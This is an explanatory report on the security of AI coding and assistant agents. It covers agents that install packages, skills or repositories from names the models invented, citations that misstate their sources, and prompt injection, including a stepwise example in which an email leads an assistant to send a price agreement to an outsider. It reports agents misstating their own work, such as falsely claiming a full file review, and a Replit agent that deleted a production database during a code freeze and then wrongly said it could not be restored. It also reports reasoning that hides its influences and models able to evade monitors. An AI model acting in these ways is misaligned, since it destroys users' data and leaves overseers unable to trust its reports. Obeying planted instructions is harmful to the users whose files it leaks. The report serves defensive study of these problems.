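| Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Run a script | 7 of 20 runs | 5 of 20 runs |
| Cursor, GPT-5.2 Codex | Misuse built-in functions | 7 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Cursor CLI, Grok Code | Run a script | 17 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 | Run a script | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 | Misuse built-in functions | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Windsurf, SWE-1.5 | Run a script | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
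| Copilot Chat, GPT-4.1 | Run a script | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Cline, KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | Run a script | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

With only 20 runs per row, the differences between tools are uncertain. Five successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to nearly 50%. All the rows also concern a single repository, which the researchers chose as their case study. Still, the complete attack worked at least four times in every tool, although Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot Chat needed a harmless follow-up question, such as how to run the project, before they read the planted files.

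The products also change quickly. In 13 to 15 of 20 runs, depending on the wording of the request, the January 2026 version of Cursor CLI, running Gemini 3 Flash, chose the address an attacker could register. The April version usually searched the web first when the user typed "clone librepods", and its error rate for that request fell to 5.6%. But when the user asked it to print the cloning command, it was still wrong in 90% of runs.

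### Agent skills

Spira and colleagues ran a similar test on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that installs skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. They asked it to install skill-vetter, the second most downloaded skill there. In 38 of 40 attempts across four models, the assistant looked for "vetter", a name that was still available to register. The researchers attribute the error to ClawHub's installation guide, which the assistant reads before each installation. The guide uses the word "skill" so often that the models seem to treat it as filler and drop it.

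Across 14 skills, 127 of 140 attempts led to a name that an attacker could have taken. The researchers had picked skills whose names looked easy to confuse, so this is not an estimate for ClawHub as a whole.

For the final stage, the researchers installed a malicious skill on their own machine and asked the assistant to use it. The skill tried to give an outsider control of the computer's command line. It succeeded in ten of ten runs with OpenClaw on two Claude models, and in ten of ten with each of two related assistants, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw. It succeeded in four of ten runs with GPT-5.4 Codex, the only model that fully inspected the skill's scripts before running them. Ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 70%.

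Yuan and colleagues ran a broader study, with 15,000 prompts and 12 systems. Depending on the system, between 6.5% and 62.0% of the distinct skill names recommended were invented. Because they counted each name only once, these rates can't be compared directly with Churilov's rates for packages. Prompts taken from real questions in developer forums produced a higher average rate of invented names (43.1%) than prompts based on descriptions of existing skills (29.4%). Many of the forum questions had no matching skill, but the systems often supplied a name anyway.

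They also published a harmless skill under a name that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had repeatedly invented. Claude Code recommended the name again. When they told it to install the skill, it found their repository and did so.

Most of the companies that Spira and colleagues informed declined to treat the problem as a flaw in their own products. GitHub replied that creating repositories under available names is expected behaviour. Cursor, OpenAI and Anthropic said the report fell outside their bug bounty programmes. Cline said it would consider warnings, and ClawHub was looking into reserving high-risk names and checking new ones more strictly.

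### Web addresses

Models invent web addresses too, and a domain is cheap to register. The largest study is *Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, which sells products that block malicious domains. Unit 42 sent 685,339 prompts about 913 brands to two models and collected 2.1 million different addresses. About 37% of them led nowhere, and Unit 42 says these contained roughly 250,000 domains that anyone could register.

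That number is hard to reconcile with Unit 42's statement in the same article that only about 87,630 of the dead addresses were on unregistered domains, and that the rest were missing pages or subdomains of registered ones. Each address belongs to one domain, so 87,630 addresses can't be on 250,000 different unregistered domains.

The study also shows little about how often ordinary users receive an invented address. Unit 42 wrote its prompts to exploit known weaknesses, for example by assuming that a certain company portal existed. It discarded replies that contained no address, so the 37% is a share of addresses, not replies. Both models, which Unit 42 does not name, were small, cheap versions from 2025.

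The article describes several domains that criminals registered after a model had invented them. In one case, on 8 March 2026, Unit 42's system produced 13 addresses on a domain resembling the one used by a national postal service's online marketplace. On 31 March, an attacker registered the domain and put up a fake shop to steal payment details. Unit 42 takes this as proof that attackers already exploit invented domains, and adds that the attacker built the site with an AI coding assistant.

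However, it gives no evidence that the attacker got the domain name from a model, or that a model sent any victims to the site. Criminals have long combined brand names with words like "login" or "business", and some of their choices will match a very long list of plausible domains by chance. In another case, the attacker had registered a fake domain for a bank in the United Arab Emirates 11 months before Unit 42's models produced it. The cases do support a more modest use, in which a bank asks models for likely fake domains and watches for their registration.

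### Which checks on names work?

Checking that a package name exists before installing the package catches ordinary mistakes but fails once an attacker has registered the name. A check on react-codeshift would have stopped the installation on 13 January 2026 but allowed it a day or two later. Methods that train a model on the results of registry lookups have the same weakness. Churilov describes how an attacker can register an invented name in advance so that such a method labels it as valid.

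*PackMonitor* (2026) checks package names while the model is still generating them. If such a monitor accepts everything in the public registry, it will also accept the attacker's package. The coding agent in *Names Can Hurt* (2026) also examines each package's registry metadata. When it finds a suspicious name, it queries the model again at a higher temperature, and after several failures it switches to another model.

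Asking the model whether a name is real hardly helps. Yuan and colleagues tried this with seven models, which rejected 90.6% of the names they had produced and recognised only 10.0% of the real skills among them. Their accuracy averaged 51% across real and invented names, about the same as random guessing.

Filters against typosquatting look for names that differ from a known name by one or two characters. Only 9.3% of the invented skill names were that close to a real skill. Such a filter might catch a larger share of invented package names, since 54 of the 104 names that all five models invented were one character away from a registered package.

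**Searching before fetching** worked well for repositories. In 1,381 runs of Cursor CLI that produced a usable address, the address was correct in 93.4% of runs when the agent had searched the web first and in 0.9% when it hadn't. But searching was optional, and how often the model searched depended on the user's wording. In tests on five repositories, Gemini 3 Flash searched in 99% of runs when the user typed "clone" and the project's name, but in 2% when the user asked for a command to print. Spira and colleagues therefore suggest changing the fetching function so that it always requires a search.

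A search can still return misleading results. Most of the systems that Yuan and colleagues tested could search the web, but they still invented names, because a phrase like "file-system-operations" brings up many pages even though no skill has that name. Attackers can also try to get their own skills into the results. Spira and colleagues registered English names for three ClawHub skills whose documentation was in Chinese. ClawHub's search then ranked the researchers' versions first and left the genuine skills out of the top ten.

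Requiring the model to choose from a list of real names reduces invention further. Yuan and colleagues retrieved the ten most relevant skill names for each question and told four open models to recommend nothing else. The share of invented names fell from 40.8% to 3.2%, but the best of the protected systems named the correct skill only about one time in six. Djire and colleagues had less success with packages. They added information from the registry to the prompts of eight small open models in four programming languages, and the rate of invented names fell in only 18 of the 32 combinations of model and language.

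**A minimum age** for domains and packages can help because attackers often act fast. Unit 42 saw malicious content appear within hours of a domain's registration, so a rule that blocks domains less than 30 days old would have kept early visitors away. Durnas recommends checking when a package first appeared and who published it, but gives no figures on how many attacks this would stop. An attacker who knows the rule can register a name and wait, and the rule also delays the use of legitimate new packages.

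A stricter check compares the package's first publication date with the model's training cutoff. If the package is newer and nothing in the context window mentions it, the model can't have learned the name from that package. The name is then either a guess or a reference to something else, and a person should review it before the package is installed.

**An approved list** is the only one of these checks that an attacker can't defeat just by registering a name. A company lists the packages, repository addresses and domains that its staff have reviewed, and ordinary code blocks everything else. The list has to include each repository's owner as well as its name, or a planted copy of librepods would pass. A list compiled automatically from a public registry wouldn't work, because it would soon include the attacker's package. Someone has to review each new package before developers can use it,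 and a reviewer who approves whatever the coding agent requests adds no protection.

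## Can anyone check what a model says?

Reviewers need something to compare an agent's output with if they are to do more than approve its requests. Suppose Ingrid's assistant reports that Halden has confirmed delivery for Thursday, that the assistant has messaged the warehouse, and that it left out the greeting because she likes short messages. The delivery date is a claim about the world, and she can check it against Halden's mail. The second claim is about the model's own actions, and the application's record of tool calls shows whether the message was sent. The third is about the model's reasons, and no record of those exists. Her saved preference was in the context window, but any part of the context may have affected the result.

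### Citations

A citation that a model writes without having searched for anything is predicted text, so it may cite a document that doesn't exist. With RAG, the application has fetched real documents, so a developer can number them, have the model write a number after each sentence, and use code to replace the number with the document's address. A citation then can't lead to a nonexistent document, but the document may not support the sentence, because the model still predicts both the sentence and the number. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) therefore separates sources that don't exist from real sources that don't support the claim. A lookup can show that a source doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real source to check whether it supports the claim.

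*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often real sources fail to support the sentences that cite them. The researchers put 11,200 questions from expert forums to ten models with web search, downloaded the pages that the models cited, and had a small model, GPT-4o mini, compare each page with the sentence citing it. Of the 761,495 citations they could assess, 30.6% misrepresented the source. The rate ranged from 12.3% for a Claude Haiku model to 44.9% for the worst model. In most cases, the page either fully supported the claim or didn't contain it at all. GPT-4o mini's judgements agreed well with those of human annotators on samples of 200.

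The researchers also rated whether each citation used a suitable kind of source for the question. For example, they counted a personal blog as unsuitable for a medical question. They found that 27.1% of citations used unsuitable sources. GPT-5 had the lowest rate, 8.0%, but it misrepresented its sources in 42.3% of citations. A company that picks a model because it cites official sources could therefore get one that often misstates them.

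Seo and colleagues call their failure rates lower bounds because they could download only 58% of the cited addresses, and the missing pages were mostly on forums, which they consider the most problematic sources. This is a good reason to think models cite unsuitable sources more often than the study measured, but it is little evidence that models misrepresent forums more often than other pages.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that search the web many times and write a long report. For the eleven commercial models in the study, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the cited page supported the facts in only 39% to 77% of cases. A reader who clicks a few links to see whether they look right would miss most of these failures.

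More searching made the reports less reliable. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. The method may exaggerate the problem because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so those sentences can count as errors even if the citation was intended only for the last one. Other tests of research agents gave milder results. In one, citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%.

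An answer can also be right when its citation is wrong. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions about the news. They answered 89% to 97% correctly with web search and 51% to 61% without it. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged AI assistants more harshly in the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which assessed whole responses instead of single answers. According to Search Engine Journal, 31% of the 2,709 responses had significant sourcing problems, and the EBU reports major accuracy problems in 20%.

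A mismatch between an answer and its citation matters most to a security team when someone acts on a detail. An administrator might ask which version of a program fixes a vulnerability and receive a version number with a link to the vendor's real security notice. If the notice lists a later version, an administrator who installs the one in the answer without checking the notice will leave the system open to attack.

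### False vulnerability reports

Plausible claims take little effort to produce, but checking them can take an expert hours. The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, had this problem with reports of security flaws. From 2019, curl ran a bug bounty with the company HackerOne, paying people who found real vulnerabilities. During 2025 and early 2026, it received so many worthless reports written with AI that it stopped the programme on 31 January 2026. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, described the decision in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting".

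He had tried milder measures first. LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software, reports that he added a question about AI use to the submission form. Three or four people answered honestly, and then people stopped admitting to it. Banning people failed because they could open new accounts, and public shaming deterred only some.

In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that by April 2026 the worthless reports had stopped and 15% to 16% of reports described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI tools became common. Nearly all reports still showed signs of AI use. When a reader asked what the project had changed, Stenberg answered that it had changed nothing and that the tools had improved. Ending the bounty may also have helped, since it removed the reward for sending in a guess. But maintainers of many other projects told him they had seen the same trend,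 which supports his explanation.

Better reports haven't reduced the maintainers' work. Reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% are confirmed, so the maintainers examine six or seven to find one vulnerability. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 11 April 2026 lists seven reports for the week, one of them confirmed. Many of the unconfirmed reports described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation, so the effort wasn't all wasted, but a well-written report about a harmless bug takes longer to dismiss than obvious nonsense.

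### What agents report about their own work

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. During a code freeze, when the agent was supposed to change nothing, it deleted his production database, which held the application's live data. Lemkin asked whether a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, could restore the data. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that Replit had told him this was impossible because all earlier versions of the database were gone. He then found that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

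Fortune (2025) attributes the false answer to the agent and reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, which differs slightly from his own account. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and, according to NDTV, said that Replit keeps backups which users can restore with one click. An attempted restore showed that the data still existed, but Lemkin might have given up on it if he had believed the agent.

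Later measurements suggest that such misstatements are common, although few have consequences this serious. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked them to review every file and state how much they had covered. All the files would have fitted in each model's context window. The researchers compared each final report with the record of tool calls, counting a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the model.

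In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. It falsely reported that the review was complete in 52.8% of these runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5% and disclosed it in 19.6%. The table shows the results for six of the models, with 100 runs each.

| Model | Read every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Falsely claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
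| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

The researchers had planted defects in the files to see how gaps in a review affected the number missed. Agents that had read every file missed 32% of the defects, while those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%. The agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

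The rates come from only five tasks, which the researchers made demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have put Anthropic's models at a disadvantage.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents against the logs. In 37.2% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went further than the log supported. That is lower than the 55% of all runs in which Smyth and colleagues found a misleading report, as one would expect from tasks that weren't designed to be difficult.

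Most of the agents had done real work. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but it had uploaded them to the wrong copy of the project. Another reported that a fix was running in production and healthy, but the health check had run on the previous version because the new one hadn't started yet. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Users needed about four more messages on average to sort out such a case.

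Agents don't always hide failure. In a pilot for *Truthgate* (2026), a small model with 4 billion weights never concealed a failure in 36 runs on programming tasks that couldn't be completed, though the true rate of concealment could still be as high as about 8%. When the prompt included the sentence "If the tests cannot all pass, say so", the model reported failure in all 12 runs. Without that sentence, it marked the task as done in 4 of 12 runs but still disclosed the problem in its written report. The tasks were simple and each contained one obvious contradiction, so results may differ on larger jobs.

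Smyth and colleagues suggest that training encourages false reports when the graders who score a model's work see only a convincing summary, because doing the whole job takes more effort than writing the few tokens needed to claim it was done. They did not test this explanation, but they cite OpenAI, which blamed false claims by its earlier model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

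### Stated reasons

Lemkin also asked the Replit agent why it had deleted the database. According to Tom's Hardware, one of its answers was that it had "panicked instead of thinking". Nobody could check this explanation against a log. The model had no memory of the deletion and produced the explanation from the text of the session, and "panicked" is a plausible word for a person to use after such a mistake.

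Many recent models write out a chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning, before they answer. Because this text comes first, it might record the real reasons for what the model does. Researchers usually test this by asking a question with and without a hint that favours one answer. When the model's answer follows the hint, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) credits this design to Turpin and colleagues, who found that models followed biases in the prompt without ever mentioning them. It also describes later work in which three reasoning models acknowledged hints much more often than ordinary models, though that study used only one kind of hint.

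A model's answer can be less informative than the reasoning behind it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used a keyword search and found that 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged a hint given to the model, compared with 28.6% of the answers. Users of a product that shows only the answer would miss most of these acknowledgements.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) uses a test closer to the way agents work. In one scenario, a county board has to vote on resettling refugees, and the model gets a cue about whether the user is liberal or conservative. The cue appears in either the user's message or a tool result, with the same wording in both. It is either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails and browsing history, from which the model has to infer them. The researchers ran 5,000 such prompts on 15 open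 models.

They counted how often an answer followed the cue (F) and, among those answers, how often the reasoning stated a decision to adapt to the user's preference (V). The share of all answers that followed the cue without saying so is then:

U = F × (1 − V)

If half the answers follow the cue and 60% of those state the decision, U is 20%.

In all 15 models, V was lower when the cue came from a tool result than when it was in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. V was also lower in every model when the cue was raw material. U, the share of answers that followed the cue without saying so, was higher for tool results than for user messages in every model. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this gap in U by no more than 7 percentage points. These differences are bad for security because much of the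 untrusted content enters through tool results.

The absolute rates are less certain than the direction of the differences. A second judging model gave higher values of V for every model tested. Pooled over the models, answers followed the cue in 43% to 58% of cases. Each question had only two sides, so some answers may have matched the cue by coincidence. Reasoning that doesn't mention a preference isn't misleading if the preference had no effect.

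The problem remains in the newest commercial models. OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is quoted in The Stack as reporting "a substantial decrease" in how well the model's chain of thought can be monitored compared with earlier models. OpenAI writes in its safety overview that Astra-class models could evade its monitors, but it bases this mostly on tests in which the model was instructed to do so. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall.

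Written reasoning is still useful to an investigator. If it contains a plan to copy a customer list, the investigator should look into that plan. But finding nothing suspicious in the reasoning doesn't rule out that something suspicious influenced the action.

### Logs, approvals and second opinions

An audit log has to record what happened even when the program under audit is wrong, so a model's own account can't serve as one. The application should write the log itself, saving each tool call, its arguments and its result as they occur, and the agent must be unable to alter it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into the 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The investigation found clear evidence of forged tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. In the *Truthgate* pilot, the host computer recorded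 every file change and reran the original tests itself, so it didn't have to rely on the agent's account.

A model's summary can also mislead the person who approves an action. Suppose the model in Ingrid's assistant writes the approval question "Send the delivery date to the warehouse?" but its tool call contains an outside address and the text of a contract. If Ingrid approves, the application sends the contract to that address. The developer can prevent this mismatch by having code display the recipient and the full message from the tool call.

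Reading the model's text more carefully may not help. For *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers tried to tell from text alone whether a model had really followed instructions about how to do a task. The majority recognised none of the 15 responses in which the model had followed them, and the volunteers agreed with each other only slightly more than expected by chance. The study was small and had one author, who deliberately chose difficult examples.

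A second model's opinion adds little if that model sees only the same text. Yang and colleagues cite research in which models acting as judges relied on confident closing language. Models can also make the same mistakes. Five models from four companies all invented the same 104 package names. An agent that delegates work to other agents has the same problem checking their reports. When Smyth and colleagues required six models to delegate, the agents read more files, but they still failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete.

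A second model is much more useful when it can examine the evidence. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report with the log of the work and asked it to find unfaithful claims. It found 60% of them. With a detailed procedure for comparing each claim with the log, it found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Much of the research on citations and stated reasons also uses models as judges, but those models could read the cited page or the reasoning text, and the researchers compared their decisions with those of people or other models.

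### What code can check cheaply

A short program can test some claims without a judge. Two of the checks in the table, file hashes and digital signatures, come from cryptography. A file hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key signed that exact data.

| Claim | Check that code can do | What remains unchecked |
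|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass" | Run the original tests on the final code | Whether the tests cover the task |
| "I reviewed every file" | Compare the file list with the log of tool calls | Whether the review was any good |
| "This is the file the supplier released" | Compare its hash with one the supplier published | Whether the supplier's file is safe |
| "Halden sent this order" | Verify Halden's digital signature | Whether the order is sensible |
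| "The contract says June 2027" | Search for the date in the contract | Whether it is the end date |
| "This input crashes the program" | Run the program with that input | Whether an attacker can exploit the crash |

These checks work only if a trusted party supplies the tests or reference values. An agent that can edit the tests can make them pass, and if it supplies the "published" hash, a match proves nothing. The agent that uploaded its work to the wrong place really had passed 225 tests. A check on the destination would have caught the mistake, but someone would have had to think of adding it.

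The last row matters for projects like curl. A person who reports a vulnerability can include an input that triggers it, and maintainers can run that input in an isolated environment before they read the explanation. No such input can show that a program has no vulnerabilities. Code also can't easily test whether a paragraph summarises a contract fairly, whether a diagnosis is correct, or why a model chose one supplier over another. For those claims, a person has to examine the underlying material or accept the risk of being wrong.

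### Is human testimony any better?

People also overstate what they have finished, misremember what they did and invent respectable reasons for it. According to LWN, Stenberg blames curl's trouble more on humans than on AI, which only made it easy for them to submit reports. Companies dealt with unreliable testimony long before they used language models. They keep receipts, have a second employee approve large payments and let auditors inspect the accounts. Similar arrangements work for agents.

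The comparison is weaker where these arrangements depend on how people behave. A detailed vulnerability report used to take hours to write, so its detail was some evidence that the writer had looked at the code. A model can produce the same detail in seconds. Two copies of one model are also likely to share many more mistakes than two employees would, because their weights are identical. And a model can't lose its job for inventing an audit, as an employee can, although its supplier can lose customers.

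Smyth and colleagues didn't have people do the same five reviews, so their results can't show that agents report less honestly than human reviewers. Agents are easier to check in one respect, because they open files only through tool calls and the application can record every call. A company normally can't tell which pages a consultant read before signing a report.

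## Why can a model not reliably tell instructions from data?

A complete log records which tool calls an agent made, but not which passage in the context window led to them. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example without an attacker, using a simulated mail client built on Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. The system prompt told the model to summarise emails and never to act on requests in them. One email, from someone planning a team event, asked the recipient to reply with the subject "Confirm". The model called the function that sends mail and confirmed.

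Daniel meant his request for a person, but the model acted on it. Someone who knows this can happen can write a malicious request for the model to act on.

### One computation for every token

A model first replaces each token's number with a long list of values called an embedding. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) points out that in a conventional model, a token has the same embedding wherever it occurs. The word "send" therefore starts with the same embedding in Ingrid's request as in a stranger's email, and the model has to infer from the surrounding tokens whether to act on the word or only read it.

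Those surrounding tokens include the role markers. An outsider normally can't insert a genuine marker, because the application's code adds them and can treat any imitation in an email as ordinary characters. But a genuine marker is just another embedding in the sequence, and attention heads carry its influence to later positions just as they carry the influence of "Thursday" or "urgent". Training usually gives the markers a strong effect, but no step in the computation uses a marker to block the text that follows it from affecting the output.

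A simplified calculation shows what follows from this. Suppose that after reading a hostile email, the model will produce either a summary or a harmful tool call, and that the probability of the tool call depends on a score s:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

If the marker for tool results sets the score at −7, the harmful call has a probability of about 0.1%. An email whose wording adds 4 to the score raises the probability to about 5%, and one that adds 8 raises it to 73%. Real models combine influences in more complex ways, but training them can still only make a probability very small, because the formula never returns exactly zero. The boundary between instructions and data is therefore a learned tendency, and an attacker can look for wording that outweighs it.

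### Why SQL injection has a cure

Databases once had a problem that looks similar. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. If a programmer builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL, the visitor can type a quotation mark that ends the search term, followed by their own SQL. The database then executes the visitor's text, an attack called SQL injection.

Parameterised queries prevent this. The application sends the database a query with an empty slot, such as "find the supplier whose name is ___". The database works out which operations the query requires before the visitor's text fills the slot, so the text can change which suppliers match but can't add an operation. If the visitor types a command to delete all invoices, the database looks for a supplier with that name and finds none.

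David C writes that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites because programmers adopted better methods and defaults after a decade of break-ins. He calls the comparison with prompt injection dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix exists. An application can place an email between markers, but the model has no equivalent of the slot that holds data in a parameterized SQL query. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", unlike Hardy's compiler, which its owners could have repaired. He fears that companies will build models into most of their applications before they understand this, and that another wave of breaches will follow.

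Users also sometimes need a model to follow instructions in the text it retrieves, whereas a database never needs to execute a supplier's name. For example, Ingrid may ask her assistant to follow the steps in the warehouse's receiving procedure, which a colleague wrote. A model that never acted on retrieved text couldn't do that. Whether a sentence counts as an instruction therefore depends on what Ingrid asked for, so marking all documents as data in advance would not settle which sentences the model should follow.

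The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and David C links to a September 2022 post by the programmer Simon Willison. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form, in which an attacker with no access to the application plants text where the application will later read it. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in his CV, knowing that a recruiter's system will use a model to score it.

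### Measuring the separation

Greshake and colleagues did not measure how well models keep instructions and data apart, so Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues defined a score for it. Let s be a task, d the data for that task, and x a stray request that has nothing to do with either. Let g(instructions, data) be the probabilities that the model gives to all possible outputs. The separation score is:

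sep(g) = E [ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

D measures how different two sets of probabilities are, and E is the average over many examples. The stray request is part of the data in the first term and part of the instructions in the second. If the model reacts the same way in both places, the score is zero.

Outsiders can't calculate this for a commercial model, so Zverev and colleagues used a practical version. They wrote questions unrelated to the task, each with a one-word answer unlikely to appear otherwise. In one example, the model must judge whether a text about a product launch is positive or negative, and the text ends by asking what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the question. A model's score is the percentage of questions it left unanswered in the data, out of those it answered when they were in its instructions. A model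 that perfectly separated instructions from data would score 100%.

Researchers tested models on 9,160 examples, first with the task in the system prompt and the data in the user's message. They then added wording that marked the data and told the model not to follow any instructions in it, using the version that worked best for each model.

| Model | Separation, plain prompt | Separation, data marked | Answered when the question was an instruction, plain prompt |
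|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% | 95.3% | 83.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% | 89.5% | 79.2% |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8% | 49.8% | 86.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3% | 30.8% | 84.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 56.9% | 56.9% | 46.7% |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2% | 92.4% | 36.7% |

The plain test is harsh, since developers train models to answer requests in the user's message. The second test is fairer. GPT-4 did well on it but still answered about 400 questions it should have ignored, and its score may have been raised because it had helped to write the examples. Gemma-2B separated instructions from data well in the plain test partly because it is a weak model that often fails to do two tasks at once. More capable models often scored lower than smaller models in the same family, so Zverev and colleagues doubted that larger models alone would solve the problem.

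All of these models are now old. *ASIDE* tested the cause more directly, on somewhat newer models. It rotated the embedding of every data token by a fixed angle, so the same word had a different embedding as data than as an instruction. After identical training, separation was 12 to 44 percentage points higher than in models that had only markers and a prompt. This is good evidence that the shared embedding is part of the problem. It can't be all of it, because on one benchmark injected instructions still succeeded in 28% of cases on average, down from 46%.

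*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* used harmless questions that did not conflict with other instructions. *Control Illusion* (2025) tested direct conflicts between the system prompt and the user's instructions. Models obeyed a single instruction in 75% to 91% of cases. When two instructions conflicted, GPT-4o did best on short prompts, following the higher-priority instruction in 63.8% of cases. A Claude model did best on longer prompts, at 47.5%. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) still calls the boundary brittle, but the evaluations it cites as evidence are from 2024 and 2025.

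More recent models resist most injection attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, 8.5%. These averages mix skilled participants with beginners, so they don't show how often a skilled attacker would succeed. No model withstood every attempt, whereas a database never runs the values passed to a parameterised query as commands.

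### Text that sounds like the user

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that a model infers who is speaking mostly from how the text sounds, rather than from the role markers. To test this, they needed a way to measure which role a model internally assigns to a passage. They placed the same ordinary web text inside the markers for each of five roles and trained a simple classifier to recognise the role from the model's internal values. Because the text was identical each time, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers.

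The researchers then applied such classifiers to 200 real conversations in each of four open models, with the users' messages relabelled as tool results. The classifiers still gave the messages an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text, and never more than 20% of being tool output, so the markers did not determine the classification. The markers also made little difference for reasoning text. In a conversation about gardening, the classifier gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning when the markers were correct, 83% when the researchers removed them, and 85% when all the text carried the user's marker.

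To test whether this confusion matters for security, the researchers asked an agent to summarise web pages that contained an order to send a secret file to an outside server. They varied only the text around the order, in 212 ways, sometimes claiming that it came from the user. In 1,000 attempts, the agent sent the file in 2% of the cases where its internal values least resembled those produced by user text, and in 70% of the cases where they most resembled them.

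This doesn't fully prove that the confusion causes the failure, because wording that resembles a user might also persuade the model in some other way. A second experiment makes the explanation more likely. Ye and colleagues added forged reasoning, written in the style of the model's own, to harmful requests. Across six OpenAI models, about 60% of these attacks succeeded, and it hardly mattered whether the forged argument was plausible or absurd. When they rephrased the same arguments in a different style, success fell from 61% to 10%. If the arguments themselves had persuaded the models, their content should have mattered more than their style.

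Position has an effect too. The further a passage was from the start of the context window, the less the model represented it as part of the system prompt, and inserting system markers made no difference. A security rule near the end of a long system prompt may therefore influence the model less than its author expects.

Ye and colleagues used the classifiers only on models with 20 to 120 billion weights, so the largest commercial models may keep roles apart better. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims more broadly that models with shared embeddings can't keep instructions and data apart at all. It measured the internal difference between instructions and user text at five layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and found that the difference was largest at layer 8 and shrank towards the output. This evidence is weaker because the two groups of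 text came from different collections, so some of the difference may reflect their subjects instead of their roles. The claim also doesn't cover designs such as *ASIDE*, which give instructions and data different embeddings.

### How an email gets a document out

Suppose an outsider wants the price agreement between Ingrid's company and Halden. He has no account at the company, but he knows her address.

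1. He writes to Ingrid in the name of a freight company. The email mentions a delivery from Halden and asks the reader to send the current price agreement to a certain address.
2. The next day, Ingrid asks her assistant what suppliers have written about deliveries. The mail search returns his email along with the real ones.
3. The model's next output is a tool call that searches the company's documents for the price agreement. The code runs the search with Ingrid's access rights and adds the agreement to the context window.
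4. The model then produces a tool call that sends the agreement to the outsider's address, and the code sends it.
5. Finally, the model writes Ingrid a summary of the deliveries, which may not mention the other two steps.

Ingrid's access rights allow both calls, so only an added check would stop them. The email contains no malicious software for a virus scanner to find.

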